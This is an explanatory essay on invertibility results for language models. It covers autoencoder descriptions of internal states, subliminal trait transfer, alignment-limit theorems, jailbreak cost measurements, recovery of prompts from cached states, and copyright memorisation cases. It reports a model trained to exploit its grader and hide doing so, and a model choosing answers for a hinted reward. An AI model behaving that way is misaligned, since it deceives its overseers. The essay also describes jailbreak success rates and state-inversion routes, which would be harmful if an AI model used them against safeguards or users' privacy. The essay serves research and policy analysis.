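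Researchers edited a description of a model's internal state to test whether the model uses the information the description mentions. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's description included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into states and steered the model with the difference between the two states. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended with a rhyme or phrase that fitted the edit, usually "mouse" or "house".

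The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for odd numbers, it gave even ones because its instructions indicated a reward for even numbers. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is better evidence that the description captured something that influences the model's choice, though almost surely no prompt produces steered states like these.

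But many claims in the descriptions are false. Lek, Xia and colleagues checked four publicly released autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026). In each, the source text either contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the claims. In a similar autoencoder that they trained, a text about a singer named Jonn Hart led to a description with several real names that were not in the text. Yet a separate model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

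The share of claims without support in the text probably overstates how often a description is wrong about the state, because a model can represent things the text does not mention, such as a planned rhyme. But this does not explain invented names well, and Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and bad writing became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training.

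Training for reconstruction rewards any words that help single out a state, whether or not they are true. It can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The true description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the reconstructor's best guess is no better on average than before and the description earns no reward. In their alternative, the reconstructor removes noise from a partly visible state, where knowing that the state is horizontal does help. This limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in useful information.

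Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify a state even if it wrongly explains what the state does. In one example, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from a similar method by Chalnev picked out the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same states.

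When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a secret code in the wording, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are true, because translation can preserve a false name as easily as a real one.

They also used an autoencoder to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it did so. The descriptions revealed the hidden motive and sometimes named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about the flaws. The autoencoder's training data did not mention the study, but its verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model and so had learned about the study too. The motive in the descriptions may therefore have come from what the verbaliser had already learned rather than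 from the states. This distinction matters for claims about what the states contain, though it may not matter to an auditor.

### Finding a hidden trait in training data

The distinction between information being present and a model using it also applies to training data. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as number sequences. Hu and colleagues recovered a hidden instruction to love an animal from such sequences, then tested whether the recovered prompts affect behaviour. When given these prompts as instructions, the model named the target animal as its favourite 88 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent with the original prompts and 4 per cent with no prompt.

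Their method also recovered the trait from some datasets that a student had trained on without acquiring it. The data contained information about the trait that ordinary training did not use. Hu and colleagues suspected that the training method was the problem, so they tried adding extra tokens to the student's instructions and, separately, training only its embeddings. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning, and some models that had shown no sign of it began to acquire the trait.

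They also found traits in ordinary preference data, after selecting the examples that best agreed with a prompt describing sycophancy or misaligned behaviour. No hidden prompt had generated these examples, so the search had no original to recover, and the prompt it returns summarises what the data favour. Training a student on the same data changes its weights, and the student may acquire the trait in a way that does not resemble following a prompt.

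## Harmful outputs, privacy and copied text in deployed systems

People now use results about preimages in arguments about AI safety, data protection and copyright. Each argument depends on a particular map, which is often different from the one in the cited theorem.

| Claim | Map the claim needs | Closest theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Training cannot remove a harmful output | Typed text to the reply a user sees | Every output vector has a preimage among arbitrary input vectors |
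| Stored internal states amount to the user's text | Prompts to the states a system keeps | Different prompts almost surely give different last states |
| A model that outputs a text has memorised it | Prompts to generated text | None, since a prompt may contain the text |

### From surjectivity to safety

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes only its weights. The Pre-LayerNorm theorem holds for all finite weights, so every output, however harmful, still has an input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, at least in theory, safety training cannot stop such models from producing harmful outputs. They treat this as further evidence that developers should not rely on training alone.

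However, the theorem's inputs are arbitrary vectors, not typed text. Someone who can feed in such vectors usually has the weights, and can remove the safety training by training the model further. Jiang and Haghtalab list this among the known attacks. The theorem therefore adds little to what such a person could already do.

It also applies to the identity function, which returns its input and so will output instructions for making a weapon to anyone who enters them. Jiang and Haghtalab accept this, and say they deliberately separated an attacker's ability to elicit an output from the model's capabilities. For text, however, most of the danger comes from the capabilities, and a model with random weights is just as surjective as one with expert-level capabilities in chemistry.

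An attacker who has to specify the whole text to find its preimage learns nothing from the model's reply. Jiang and Haghtalab call the risk for language models moderate for this reason, but they point out that robots are different because an attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit someone, and the harm comes from the movement itself.

They also argue that an attacker may need to know only part of a text, if producing that part makes the model likely to continue with something the attacker doesn't know. This is a fair point, but the continuation depends on what the model has learned, which surjectivity does not describe. They leave open how much of an output an attacker has to know in advance.

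The companies that run these models also care how much an attacker gains. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) partly by the gain in capability. A prompt that already contains the harmful text would presumably score close to zero on that criterion.

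An output filter changes the map from prompts to replies. Suppose a model can produce every text, but a filter replaces each reply on a blocked list with a refusal. The blocked texts then have no preimage under the combined system, even though the model alone is onto. The filter blocks only the texts it detects, and a theorem by Ball and colleagues shows that a fast filter can fail against a specially built model.

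Nor would a proof that a model is not onto make it safe, since the texts it cannot reach might all be gibberish.

### An argument about behaviour instead of exact texts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a result about typed prompts where the target is a kind of behaviour, so an attacker does not have to know the output in advance. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the map sends each prompt to the average score of the sentence that follows.

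They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Suppose the bad source's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. Under the theorem's assumptions, some prompt then brings the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any positive ε. A prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

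sentences is long enough. Here β measures how easily a sentence from the bad source can be told apart from one by the good source.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is writing. Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 10. Each sentence typical of the bad source then multiplies the odds that it is writing by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Those odds are about 1 to 2 after two such sentences and about 10,700 to 1 after three. Making α a thousand times smaller lengthens the required prompt by only 0.7 of a sentence. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one has the same effect.

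The theorem requires the bad source to stay bad after every prompt and the two sources to remain distinguishable as the text grows, although an appendix allows the difference between them to shrink slowly. Wolf and colleagues leave out these conditions when they summarise the theorem as covering any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing, and *Emergence World* (2026) gives a similar summary.

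A nonzero probability of harmful output does not guarantee that some prompt can make it more likely. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand. No prompt can raise that rate. The model also has no persistently bad source, because the probability of n harmful sentences in a row is 1/1000ⁿ, which falls below any fixed α as n grows.

Safety training might break the assumption in a similar way, by teaching a model to return to good behaviour after bad text, but this has to be tested. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on personality traits and opinions, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They could not extract the two sources from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋.

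For agreeableness, the fitted curve implied that about three sentences would be enough to produce the change, similar to the observed number. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The chat model still tried to avoid the bad behaviour in some replies.

This is reasonable evidence that the assumptions roughly described one 2023 model. It is weaker evidence about dangerous technical help, because a model can express a disagreeable opinion without any expertise, and a reply can score badly without being useful to an attacker.

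Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the model before safety training. They conjecture that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

### The incompleteness argument

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, announced it as a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI.

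The proof adapts Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given string. A very short program can output a million repetitions of the letter a, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Chaitin showed that, once n is large enough, a fixed, reliable proof checker cannot confirm for any particular string that its shortest program is longer than n. Otherwise, a program shorter than n could search through all possible proofs until it found one of this kind and then print the string, contradicting the proof.

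Vassilev applies this argument to prompts that a policy blocks. For such a prompt x, the checker cannot verify the true statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n".

This statement concerns only how far x can be compressed, not whether x is harmful, whether a filter detects it or how the model replies. The theorem therefore does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy. For example, a service could give fixed, harmless answers to ten approved questions and refuse everything else. It would block infinitely many prompts, including some whose compressibility the checker cannot verify, but no prompt would get a harmful reply.

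The proof also uses a program that lists all the prohibited prompts. If "prohibited" means blocked by the filter, the theorem is about prompts that the filter stops. If it means harmful, the proof assumes that a program can recognise every harmful prompt, as a perfect filter would have to.

Vassilev gives a second version for models with finite context windows. But these models have a finite set of possible prompts, so if the policy defines which prompts are harmful, a list of them would in principle be a perfect filter. Nobody could write or store that list, so the obstacle is practical rather than logical.

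The finite proof also has a technical problem. Its search program has to include the filter, and a filter with a billion parameters takes up about 16 billion bits. A million-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 contains only about 17 million bits. The search program would be roughly a thousand times longer than the prompt it prints, so there would be no contradiction.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. He recommends constant testing, frequent updates and preparation for quick recovery, to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. He also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt.

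### What measured failure rates add

The ten-question service is secure but nearly useless. Real filters also trade usefulness for security, but to a lesser degree. Anthropic says that its classifiers block requests unless they look very clearly safe, and that it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer wrongly blocked requests and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

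A test that counted only refusals would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

Tests of deployed systems study the map that matters for misuse, from typed text to the reply that gets past all the safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes tests of four models with several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI estimated how much a low-effort attacker would have to spend to find a reusable attack, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

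Developing an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

The existence arguments cannot explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. If these models are all Pre-LayerNorm transformers, as most current language models are, the surjectivity theorem applies equally to each. FAR.AI attributes the difference to defences that some developers have already built and others could copy. It cautions that its figures do not guarantee safety, since it did not try every attack. It also warns that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many reusable attacks.

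Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. In practice, an attack that fails once will often fail again, and a provider can suspend an account after repeated attempts.

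These results are much better evidence than surjectivity that safeguards can fail. Each success shows that some typed prompt leads to a harmful reply. The rates also measure how often this happens in the test, though they may not carry over to attackers who behave differently.

### When internal states leave the device

The privacy claim starts from a more suitable theorem, because Nikolaou and colleagues study the map from prompts to internal states. How much of a prompt a system exposes depends on which states it stores or sends and on who has the weights.

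In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting states to a server, which runs the rest. The text never leaves the device, but the server receives a state for every token. Anyone who has these states and the weights of the first layers can recover the text one token at a time. The server's operator has those weights if it supplied the model.

Ordinary chat services receive the text directly, but they also create copies of the information in it. A provider may keep a prompt's key-value cache between messages, reuse it for prompts with the same opening, or move it to another machine. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes up about 131,000 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, while a token is typically about four characters. Providers have a reason to delete such a large cache quickly, but until they do, it contains vectors for every position in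 the prompt.

Engineers may also log internal states to monitor a model, find faults or train probes. These logs may be kept after the conversation ends, and people who aren't allowed to read users' messages may be able to open them. Nikolaou and colleagues name leaked caches, shared inference and interfaces that expose internal states as natural settings for their recovery method, though they do not develop a full attacker model.

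"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" calls hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argues that they should carry the same data-protection duties as the text. The experiments support this well when someone has the weights and the states at every position. In that case, deleting a conversation but keeping its states would leave the text recoverable. Adding noise to the states is not an easy solution if the model still has to use them.

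The case is weaker for a log that keeps only the last state of each prompt, since decoders recover little of a long prompt from it. But someone with the model's weights can still check a guess at the prompt against that state, and an employer or insurer may only want to confirm that a message named a particular illness.

### What data protection law asks

Injectivity does not settle the legal question. Encryption with a fixed key is also injective, yet the ciphertext is unreadable without the key. For internal states, the weights serve as the key, and anyone can download the weights of an open model.

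The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, taking into account the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for one recipient but not for another, depending on whether the recipient can identify the people concerned.

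If regulators apply this approach to internal states, a cached message that identifies someone should count as personal data when the model is open, because researchers have recovered short prompts from such states within minutes. A cache stolen from a secret model is harder to classify. The thief lacks the weights, but Dong and colleagues' trained decoder recovered much of the text without them. The provider has the weights, so its duties are clearer than the status of the data when someone else holds it.

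The Hamburg data protection authority's discussion paper of July 2024 addresses a different map, from training data to model weights. It argues that language models do not store personal data, because training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues note that this argument does not cover the states a model computes from a user's prompt. The Hamburg paper also accepts that people can have rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs. One can therefore accept its view of weights and still treat internal states as a form of the user's input.

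The map from training data to weights cannot be injective in practice. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, or 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only two bits of information after compression, the training text would contain over 200 times as much information as the weights can hold. The weights therefore cannot determine all of the text, but they can hold parts of it word for word.

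The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious view than Hamburg in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It said that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. Like Hamburg's view, the opinion concerns models rather than the states they compute for users, but it makes extraction measurements relevant to privacy as well as copyright.

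### Does producing a text prove memorisation?

Jiang and Haghtalab used chosen input vectors to make GPT-2 produce news sentences that could not have been in its training data. They therefore urge caution about inferring from an output that a model trained on private or copyrighted text, especially when the input is unusual.

The experiment has little bearing on ordinary disputes, because people type prompts rather than choose vectors. But a typed prompt can also supply the output, as when a user asks a model to repeat a sentence. To show memorisation, a test therefore has to rule out that the text came from the input.

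One way is to require a short prompt. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), Schwarzschild and colleagues search for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text under greedy decoding. They divide the text's length in tokens by the prompt's, and count the text as memorised if the ratio is above one. A 50-token quotation produced by a ten-token prompt has a ratio of five. A prompt that includes the quotation and asks the model to repeat it is longer than the quotation, so it gives a ratio below one.

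The threshold of one is a convention, because ordinary text is predictable. Suppose a model needs an average of three bits per token to specify a 50-token passage, or 150 bits in all. A prompt of ten GPT-2 tokens can carry up to 156 bits. So a ten-token prompt could in principle pick out a passage the model had never seen, if the model happened to map such prompts to the right passages.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran the test on two controls, random strings and news articles published after the model was trained, and neither passed. A high ratio is good evidence of memorisation when the same search fails on comparable unseen text. A low ratio is weaker evidence that the model has not memorised a text, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt.

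The other approach takes the prompt from the book itself instead of searching for one. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues give a model 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of those next 50 tokens, each given the correct text before it.

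The product reaches one half only if the model gives the correct token a typical probability of about 98.6 per cent at every step. At a typical probability of 30 per cent, the product would be about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. Even a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts is therefore far too common to be a coincidence, unless it is very predictable, like a list of numbers, or the prompt already contains it. The researcher fixes the prompt in advance, using the text that precedes the passage, so nobody can tune the prompt to include the answer.

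Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering about 42 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel, each with a probability of at least one half, but only about 0.13 per cent of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. A result for one famous book therefore does not show that the model memorised most of the books it trained on. The model may also have learned a famous passage from quotations on websites, so the test does not identify which copy the model learned from.

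### How courts have treated copied outputs

OpenAI raised the problem of suitable inputs in its 2024 defence against the *New York Times*. It argued that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get near-copies of its articles, and had put parts of those articles into the prompts. Those facts could be relevant to how often ordinary users see copied text, but they are a poor explanation for a long, exact continuation that was not in the prompt. By the calculation above, even one success in 10,000 attempts would be far more than chance would produce.

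In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US copyright case that Richard Kadrey and other authors brought, Judge Chhabria noted in June 2025 that even prompts designed to draw out training data had gotten Meta's Llama models to reproduce no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. He ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had not given enough evidence of harm to the market for their work.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also in June 2025, Judge Alsup distinguished what a model stores from what users receive. He assumed the authors were right that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books. But the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had reached users, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users. He held that training on the books was fair use, and said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. The relevant map from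 prompts to outputs was therefore the whole service, including its filter.

A Munich court went further in November 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's outputs and held that the model had memorised them, because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The prompts were simple, and the court held OpenAI, not the users who typed them, responsible for the outputs. It also held that the memorised lyrics in the weights were copies under German law.

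A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London reached a different conclusion about the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that a model that does not store or reproduce the works it trained on is not an "infringing copy" under UK law. Getty had dropped its claim about the model's outputs before the judgment. The two courts applied different laws to different kinds of models, and the Munich court had word-for-word outputs to compare with the training data.
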